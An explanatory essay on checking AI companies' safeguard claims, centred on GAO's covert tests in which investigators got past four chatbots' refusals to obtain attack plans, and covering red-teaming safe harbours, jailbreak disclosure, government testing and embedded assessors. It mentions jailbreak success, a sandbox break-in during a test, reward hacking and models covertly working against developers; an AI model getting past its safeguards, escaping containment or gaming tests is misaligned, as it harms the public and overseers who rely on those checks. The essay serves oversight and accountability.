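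The investigators posed as ordinary users and didn't tell the developers. They tested each of four chatbots on one scenario. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for instance by refusing, but the investigators got past them with techniques that GAO describes as common. In less than 12 hours of testing, each chatbot had given them information that could help someone plan and carry out the attack. GAO noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

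A chatbot can confidently present a plan that wouldn't work, so GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance of the places involved and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the explosive device would work. GAO judged the plans "largely viable", though International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that they contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers. The investigators changed some checks for safety, and they didn't try every instruction. They judged whether the information would help a planner, and GAO makes no claim about whether an actual attack would have succeeded.

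This is a more careful check than most jailbreak tests get, including FAR.AI's, which didn't establish whether the answers were correct.

### Too few trials for a ranking

All four companies sent GAO written comments. Anthropic objected that the tests involved too few trials for statistical significance, captured a single point in time and couldn't support a comparison between chatbots. GAO agreed on all three points.

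The random assignment stopped the investigators from giving the easier scenario to a chatbot they expected to fail. But they tested each chatbot only once, on one scenario, so a ranking still wouldn't be fair. A chatbot that failed after two hours might have had an easier subject or a luckier investigator than one that lasted ten.

Four tests still say something about how often such attempts succeed. If every test had the same chance p of success, all four would succeed with probability p⁴. To find the lowest p that is reasonably compatible with the result, set this to 5%:

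p⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.47.

A team like GAO's could therefore expect to succeed in roughly half of such tests or more. That estimate assumes the four chatbots are interchangeable, which they aren't. For any single chatbot, one success in one test gives a lower bound of only 5% on the success rate, so GAO's result can't establish whether the investigators would usually have beaten ChatGPT's safeguards or were lucky.

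For some purposes the success rate hardly matters. If a company claims its safeguards stop an ordinary customer with a day to spend from getting help with a bombing, a tester who gets real help even once under the same conditions has shown that the claim is wrong.

### Would a search engine have done as well?

Anthropic also objected that GAO couldn't measure uplift because it had no baseline without AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO replied that a controlled comparison with internet searches would be useful but that measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of its work.

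That reply is hard to reconcile with GAO's own summary, in which GAO concedes that the information wasn't new but claims that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO had no comparison group to support this claim about speed. It could have given other investigators the same scenarios, the same 12 hours and only a search engine, then asked experts to grade all the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The result isn't obvious, because in the trial with novices in a biology laboratory, about as many people finished the core tasks without AI as with it. Chatbots are probably better suited to planning on paper than to laboratory work, so GAO may well be right, but it hasn't shown this.

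The objection that the information is already public is weaker as a defence of the safeguards. OpenAI told GAO that its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate elsewhere. By that rule, a chatbot that helps someone plan an attack has failed even if the facts are publicly available. GAO's tests are therefore good evidence that the safeguards didn't work as the companies intended, but weak evidence of how much more dangerous this made anyone.

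### Who supplied the details?

GAO's investigators built the finished plans from the chatbots' replies, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from the rest. In response, GAO pointed to added detail in its description of its methods and repeated that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack.

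The complaint matters because a plan can be viable because of what the investigators contributed. Suppose a plan contains 40 details, of which 30 first appeared in the investigators' own messages, 6 in the chatbot's replies and 4 on websites. In that case, the chatbot mostly tidied up what the investigators had told it. A tester can record the source of each detail during the conversation and publish the totals without the details. Someone still has to judge how important each detail is, since the chatbot's 6 might be the ones the investigators couldn't have worked out for themselves.

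A related dispute concerns what to count. According to FedScoop, which drew on a video interview that GAO produced, Walsh said that one company had discussed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts with the agency. About a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful than the investigators had asked for. FedScoop doesn't name the company, but OpenAI is a likely candidate, because it reviewed 325 responses and said that three of them fell short of its policies. If those three came from the 325, the failure rate was

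3 / 325 ≈ 0.9%.

A company could fairly report that number in a system card. Walsh replied that the investigators still got what they were after. The number and Walsh's reply can both be right, because someone can assemble a harmful plan from replies that each look acceptable, or from three harmful ones among hundreds of harmless ones. Counting replies makes sense for a developer looking for mistakes to fix, but testing whether safeguards stop attacks requires counting attacks. Here, the safeguards failed to stop the only attack tried.

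### OpenAI's replay on a newer model

All four companies also told GAO that the tests were out of date because their products had since improved. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Improvement since then is plausible, given how much Grok's safeguards changed between 2025 and 2026. But a company that releases a new model every few months can make this objection to any test that takes longer than that to publish. Google and OpenAI had already made it about the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test with supposed 13-year-olds.

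OpenAI reran the requests that had produced the 325 responses, this time on the newer GPT-6 Astra, and reported that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Astra also refused the requests that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered failures. Nobody outside the company has verified these results.

Even if OpenAI reported the replay accurately, it doesn't show how Astra would handle a person who adapts to its refusals. GAO's investigators could base each request on what the older model had just told them. A person whose 40th request Astra refused would have written a different 41st, but the replay continues with the old one. A model can therefore refuse every request in the replay and still be vulnerable to the next one a person would have tried. The 325 requests have also lost most of their value for future tests, now that OpenAI has them.

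A better check would be to give GAO's investigators another 12 hours with Astra, again without warning. If they failed, that would support OpenAI's claim much more strongly than the replay does, though a single failed attempt could easily be due to luck.

SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), the company behind Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently according to risk, and that the paid, US-based accounts GAO used are lower risk than free or foreign ones. The result may therefore not apply to a free account opened abroad. This is a rather weak defence, because a person planning an attack in an American city could easily have a paid American account. The difference in moderation is still a reason for the next tester to try several kinds of account.

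### Why a refusal is harder to interpret than a failure

A claim that a safeguard stops a certain kind of user covers everything that user might try, so one confirmed failure refutes it. No number of refusals can prove the claim, because an approach the tester didn't try might still work.

An outsider also can't see why a request failed. The same message on the screen can have several causes, and the evidence that would distinguish them is inside the company:

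| What the tester sees | What may have caused it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A polite refusal | The model's training, an input filter, or a restriction on the account | The filter's log |
| An answer that later disappears | An output filter, a reviewer, or a software fault | Moderation and error logs |
| A poor answer | Lack of skill, deliberate underperformance, or damage done by the jailbreak | A run on a helpful-only model |
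| A closed account | A safety monitor, a human reviewer, or an unrelated fraud check | The account's record |

GAO ran into two of these problems. Two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether this was a safety measure or an error. Its public summary still lists the removal of information among the safeguards its prompts triggered, although the evidence doesn't establish that the removal was a safeguard.

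Another company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. An outside tester can see that the user already had the plan by then, while the company might count the suspension as a success in its own statistics because it caught a dangerous user. Suspension could still have hindered someone who needed more help later, and a company that also alerted the police might have stopped the attack. The covert test measured how quickly the ban came, which a test with bans switched off can't do.

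Not knowing which layer acted can hide a serious fault. Suppose a chatbot's trained refusals stop 99.9% of plainly harmful requests, and its separate filter has crashed without anyone noticing. A tester who sends 200 such requests will see nothing but refusals with probability

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

If a product has two layers of safeguards and only its refusals still work, an outside tester would most likely still report a perfect score. The loss of the other layer would matter as soon as somebody found a way around the refusals.

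Outsiders can sometimes infer what blocked a request and why. In FAR.AI's tests, some blocks came before the model had produced anything, which pointed to a filter. If a system blocks a harmful request and also a harmless one that uses the same alarming words, it may be reacting to the words rather than the request's purpose. Such clues support a guess about one version of a product. The developer can check that guess in its logs within minutes, so outside tests are often most useful for raising questions that only the developer can answer.

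### Testing against the terms of use

To find out whether safeguards work, outsiders have to try to get past them, which a company's terms may forbid. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, banned users from bypassing its protective measures. Testers could therefore lose their accounts. A congressional audit office could presumably manage without a chatbot account, but the loss would be more serious for a doctoral student who depends on hers for other research.

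The automatic systems that enforce such terms check only what she types, which looks exactly like an attack. It would be worrying if they didn't suspend her. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of suspension or legal action discourages public-interest research. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these an inadequate substitute, partly because the company chooses who gets in.

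US law gives outside testers limited protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still sue, and it's uncertain whether coaxing a chatbot into giving bad advice counts as security research. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI research from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

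Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted the companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to protect these researchers' accounts. A company could do this by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, and by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

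An attacker could claim to be a researcher, and exempting approved accounts from a company's monitors would create an unguarded route like Anthropic's contractor platforms. Restoring testers' accounts after the test avoids both problems. A tester could register her plan and account with an independent body that keeps both secret from the developer until the test ends. The company's systems would treat her like any other user, and if they suspended her, she would record when. The independent body would then confirm her identity, and the company would restore her account. An attacker who hadn't registered in advance would gain nothing by inventing a research project later.

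A company's promise can't protect a tester from the criminal law. In Britain, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Academic research can count as one, but the limits are unclear, which may deter students. Testers can reduce the risk by using harmless stand-ins where possible. Research on the jailbreak tax, for example, used models that had been made to refuse ordinary maths questions. Stand-ins work for studying jailbreaks in general, but they can't show whether a particular product will help someone build a bomb.

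### Where to send a jailbreak

A tester who finds a jailbreak then has to decide whom to tell. Companies have differed on whether they pay for such reports. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it paid for conventional security flaws but excluded jailbreaks, while Anthropic's 2024 bounty paid for universal ones. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT Agent's biology safeguards, but only to accepted applicants, who had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

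Confidentiality makes sense for a working method of getting biological weapons advice. But when an agreement also covers the existence of the finding, the public learns about it only if the company chooses to publish it. A company could then announce that outside experts had tested its safeguards while the experts couldn't say how the tests went. This matters because nobody can check a company's claims about its testing from an ordinary account. In response to GAO's tests, for instance, OpenAI said that it rigorously tests its safeguards "internally and with external experts", in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026).

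A narrower agreement could keep the method secret but let the tester disclose that a jailbreak exists, which version it affects, how long it took to find and whether a fix has worked. These facts wouldn't help an attacker much beyond showing that a jailbreak is worth looking for.

Longpre and colleagues returned to the problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) with three proposals. Testers would report flaws on a standard form, developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect those who report them, and a shared service would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. The shared service matters more for AI than for most software because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. A tester who tells only one company may therefore leave several products exposed.

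A standard form could also prevent some arguments about severity. Both sides in the dispute over the jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline would at least have had the same facts if a form had recorded how many harmful requests the jailbreak worked on and how good the answers were.

### How much to publish

GAO withheld its prompts and its methods for getting past the safeguards, and it labelled the chatbots A to D so readers can't tell which one produced which plan. Its reason was that the details could help others reproduce the tests. Walsh described a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish anything, and said that staying silent would have meant ignoring the problem.

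There is a strong case for withholding the prompts. They had worked on four products with a very large number of users, the companies might not have closed every gap, and readers don't need the prompts to understand the result. Hiding the products' names is more debatable. Had they been published, people would surely have ranked the products, which the data can't support. But without the names, a school or hospital choosing between the four chatbots learns nothing about any one of them, and no company has to answer for a particular failure.

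Withholding test details also hurts developers, who can't easily fix a jailbreak, or show that they already have, if they can't reproduce it. OpenAI had enough of the requests to replay them, but in October an Anthropic executive was still asking GAO for any additional detail it could share "so that we can reproduce the results", according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO could confidentially give each company the full transcripts of the tests on its own product, and let an independent expert read all four sets to confirm that the published summary is fair.

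Outside testers could time their disclosures as software security researchers often do, by telling the company first and publishing after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, whether or not a fix is ready. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. This approach suits jailbreaks less well, because a developer may fix the exact wording that a tester reported while close variations still work. If a jailbreak could help someone build mass-casualty weapons, it might be better to publish on schedule that the safeguard failed, but withhold the method until someone has retested the fix with variations, or permanently.

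Officials can also withhold too much. In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia. Participants attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. According to *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025), by the WIRED journalist Will Knight, NIST finished its report on the exercise by the end of the Biden administration but never published it. People familiar with the matter told Knight that the report was one of several documents held back for fear of a clash with the incoming administration.

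The 139 bypasses aren't comparable with GAO's four. They included getting systems to produce misinformation or leak personal data, and the total means little without the number of attempts. Developers also entered their systems in the exercise openly, so it couldn't test how a company responds to an attacker it doesn't know about. The more useful result may have been participants' criticism of NIST's own framework for assessing AI risks, which they were trying out. They found some of its categories too poorly defined to use in practice. NIST could have withheld all 139 methods and still published that criticism, which would have helped other testers but not attackers.

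## How can anyone check a claim that safeguards were tested?

To judge a claim like "We tested our safeguards with outside experts", a reader needs details of the testing, and the company holds most of them. OpenAI made a similar statement to GAO about its own testing. A company could truthfully make this claim after letting a government team attack its filters for four months and fixing whatever the team found. It could also do so after hiring two consultants for an afternoon, giving them an old version of the model and ignoring their report.

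### What to ask about a test

These questions cover most of what a reader needs to know:

1. Which version of the model did the experts test, and which safeguards were on?
2. Who were they, and what relevant experience did they have?
3. How many people took part, and how long did each of them spend?
4. What could they see and change that an ordinary user can't?
5. Who chose them, and who paid them?
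6. What counted as a failure, and did someone write that down before the test began?
7. What did they find, including attacks that nearly worked?
8. What did the company fix?
9. Did anyone test the fix, using variations of the original attack?

Payment matters because a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with the client. Readers should know whether the tester was paid, though payment doesn't make a report wrong (companies also pay the accountants who audit them). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them.

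OpenAI has published advice that covers part of this list. The company recommends that evaluators who attack a safeguard describe the behaviour they looked for, the configuration they tested, how they tried to bring out the behaviour, and how much effort they could put in.

The total hours spent testing a safeguard don't show who did the testing or how long each person spent. In 2025, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biology safeguards across three campaigns. That total could mean 500 hours each from ten experts or five hours each from 1,000 people. OpenAI referred readers to two of its system cards for more information.

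*Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, includes OpenAI's answers about an older model, o3. OpenAI named its outside testers, among them the US and UK institutes, METR and Apollo Research, and said they received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch. But it reports their findings in its system cards only "where possible and relevant". Since OpenAI decides what is relevant, a reader can't assume that an unreported finding was a good one.

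### Three claims from 2026

The table takes one safeguard claim about each of three 2026 models, as the developer reported it, and applies some of the questions.

| | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Grok 4.6 (xAI) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" | The model complied with 0.04% of requests in a standard set of jailbreaks | The model refused 91.5% of adversarial cyber prompts |
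| Testers | Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Trajectory Labs | xAI | OpenAI |
| Effort | Up to 400 turns per automated attempt; just over two days by the Institute; five days by Trajectory Labs | A fixed set | A fixed set |
| What got through | 5% of tasks for the automated attacker; several steps of an attack for the Institute | 0.04% of requests | 8.5% of prompts |

Anthropic's claim is the vaguest of the three, but its evidence is the easiest to examine. Anthropic named the outside testers and reported their partial successes, so a reader can dispute its conclusion, for instance by arguing that two days is a short test. Trajectory Labs attacked an older model with very similar safeguards, so a reader has to decide how far that result applies to Fable 5.

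The percentages for Grok and Astra depend on how hard each company's chosen requests were, even though they look more exact. A reader who can't see the requests can't tell whether 0.04% reflects strong safeguards or outdated jailbreaks. But both companies have disclosed more than these figures. xAI separately published LatchBio's comparison of successive versions of Grok 4.6, which partly answers the question about retesting.

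SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra covers more of the list than any of these three claims. It dates each version and describes the active safeguards, so a reader can follow a problem from its discovery through the fix and the retest.

System cards are poorly suited to answering the last two questions because companies publish them when they release a model, and many fixes come later. A developer could add dated updates that list each serious jailbreak by number, without describing its method, and record when someone retested it.

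### From the company's word to an audit

One can roughly rank the evidence for a safeguard claim by how difficult it would be for the company to hide a bad result.

If a reader has only the company's word, the company could be hiding anything, including that nobody ran a test. It risks its reputation if an employee or a court case exposes a lie, but until then the reader has nothing to examine.

Published results are better because outsiders can criticise them. Stein-Perlman could question xAI's refusal test for Grok 4 because xAI had described the kind of query it used. But a company can choose which results to publish. Suppose its safeguards are weak, but a short test still has a 30% chance of finding nothing. If the company runs five independent tests, at least one will find nothing with probability

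1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

A company could run five tests and publish only one, and every number in the report would still be accurate. One remedy is to announce tests before they start, so that people notice if a result never appears. The AI Security Institute does something related internally. Before it receives a model, it writes down and approves its methods, its scoring rules and the kinds of claim it expects to make.

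A named outside tester has its own reputation to protect, and journalists can ask it whether the company's summary is fair. But the tester may have signed an agreement that prevents it from answering, and the company may have described only the tests that went well.

A company can't bury the result if the tester is free to publish, but anything the tester couldn't access can remain hidden. GAO could publish without asking the companies, but it couldn't see their logs. METR has assessed some models in partnership with their developers and others, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with no company involvement. A tester that depends on a developer for access may soften its report to be invited back, even if it takes no money from the developer.

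An auditor with access to records can find the four tests that the company omitted and check whether the filters ran on every route and what engineers changed after the red team left. But the records may be incomplete. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of flagged messages, so an auditor who looked only at the flags would have seen nothing wrong.

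An auditor can also have more records than anyone could read. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and, after two further invitations, six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged to be significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

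The ranking is therefore only a rule of thumb. Testers who spend a rushed week with a company's records may learn less about its filters than people with only ordinary accounts who attack them for months.

### What government institutes can do

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart get much deeper access than most outside testers, but both depend on developers' cooperation. The US body, long known as CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

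The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that the Institute, since renamed, is not a regulator, will not designate any system as safe and will have no responsibility for release decisions. A company that writes "tested by the UK government" in a system card is therefore describing a test with no pass mark. The Institute argued in 2024 that the science was too new for its tests to serve as certification.

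To test safeguards properly, the AI Security Institute wants a helpful-only model alongside the release version, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, permission to train the model further, and regular discussions with the company's own testers. In 2025, OpenAI gave it much of this for the work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, along with unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy documents and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic gave both governments' researchers access to its system of classifiers and to Claude at several stages of development. The Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it relied on non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and describes the collaborations as voluntary.

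Such access makes testers more efficient, but it also changes what their results mean. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures the Institute found would have been much harder for a malicious user to find without the same access. A jailbreak that took the Institute ten hours might take an outsider weeks, so a fair summary has to state both how long the testers took and what access they had.

Testers often have little time because companies want to release their models. The Institute's 2024 plan has three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, the Institute adds manual attacks, which take another one to two weeks. The most thorough tier, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials with human volunteers, can take several weeks.

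A short test makes a good result much easier to get. Suppose an expert needs ten working days on average to find a universal jailbreak and has the same chance of success at every moment. The probability of finding one within t days is

1 − e^(−t/10).

That gives testers about an 18% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in two days and a 63% chance in ten. About four times out of five, a company that allowed only two days could truthfully report that government experts had found no universal jailbreak, even though an attacker with a month would probably find one.

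To gain time, the Institute has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one the company will release. It acknowledges that nobody has worked out how similar the two must be. This may be a reasonable compromise for testing capabilities, but it looks riskier for safeguards, since two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra behaved in opposite ways when asked about evading screening.

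The Institute also needs to protect its tests from the developer, which could log the test requests and train its filters on them. It therefore asks for guarantees against logging and tries not to reveal its full method.

### The American reports that stopped

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the government test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

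The public can check a company's claim against these tests only if somebody publishes the results. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. The centre has no permanent head and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

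The federal framework for testing AI models is hard to check too. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. A month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House still hadn't released it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If a company claimed to have followed the framework, readers couldn't check its tests against the text.

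CAISSI still publishes guidance. On 16 October, it and two other agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these include attacking one's own controls before using them and having independent auditors assess those controls and the systems that detect incidents. This is good advice, and if the auditors could publish their results, those results would be more useful to the public than the government's.

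### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after a similar pledge from Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms before starting work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* answers many of the questions on the list:

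| Question | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Version | A handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally |
| Testers | Transluce staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve |
| Time | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Unedited chains of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts of earlier runs, and safety case documents |
| Payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace |
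| Publication | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions |

Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can judge the refusals for themselves.

In the pilot, Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Such checks on a company's testing are rarer than tests of its models. The pilot won't show whether a jailbreaker can get past OpenAI's filters.

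Some of the other assessors will look at safeguards more directly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess the model's behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish.

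Many researchers objected that these arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. If other employees approach Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

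OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to more people and can ask the company for formal statements about things they have learned informally.

The objection about staff is serious. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the warning signs another team had seen in May. They would have sincerely told an assessor that nobody had seen the sandbox fail, while a casual conversation with the right engineer could have revealed the problem within minutes.

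The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work that nobody was forcing it to allow, but still hasn't kept Altman's promise. That view seems about right. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which should make it clearer whether the pilot will lead to the access Altman described.

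### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Attackers read safety reports and could use a published jailbreak to get help with biological weapons. A detailed description of a filter can help someone avoid it, and it may also help a competitor that didn't pay to develop it.

But these reasons justify withholding only a few of the answers on the list, mainly the method behind each jailbreak and some details of the safeguards. Withholding the number of testers does not protect the public, even if a company cites security as its reason.

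A tester can publish a redacted report and give the full version to a body that can keep it confidential. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce may state publicly that the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings and can also hear disputes.

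This protects readers against a report whose redactions have reversed its meaning. It protects them less against a committee that reads bad news and does nothing, since readers won't know what the committee read. A reviewer from outside the company, such as a regulator or a rival firm's auditor, would be more convincing, although each additional reader adds some risk of a leak.

Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is harder to justify than redacting a jailbreak, because a model can cause harm before it is released. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and people outside OpenAI had at least as much interest in whether the sandbox worked as people inside the company. A report could state whether an unreleased model's containment held without revealing the model's name or abilities.

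### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law gives readers some help, mostly by requiring companies to disclose information and less by making them accept outside checks.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by running and documenting adversarial tests, and to reduce serious risks. Developers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but the Act doesn't oblige them to publish their red-team results. The Office can also evaluate a model itself, so the Act allows for independent verification but doesn't guarantee it for every model.

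A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show they comply with the Act. As quoted by METR, it asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. That makes it harder to define a risk so vaguely that no test result could count as reaching it. Signatories also commit to testing and, with some exceptions, to using independent outside evaluators. They agree to send the AI Office a report on each model, though the public may get only a summary.

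California's Senate Bill 53 works mainly through disclosure. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The requirement to "comply with" the framework lets the state enforce a company's own policy. When the journalist Rocket Drew found in 2025 that xAI had released a coding model in breach of its policy, the main consequence was embarrassment, but a similar breach now could bring a penalty.

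With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It could comply by reporting that none were. The law lets companies redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they have to explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

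New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also largely a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois will add an audit requirement from 2028. Until then, none of the three states requires developers to let an outside auditor check whether their safeguards work.

A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal records. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The case may make public more evidence about OpenAI's safeguards than any system card has, though a settlement could keep much of it private.

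Leading companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. OpenAI says the accord includes a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls, and cites its four embedded assessors as support for that commitment. On paper, the accord goes further towards independent verification than California's law. But the Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance, and that companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.
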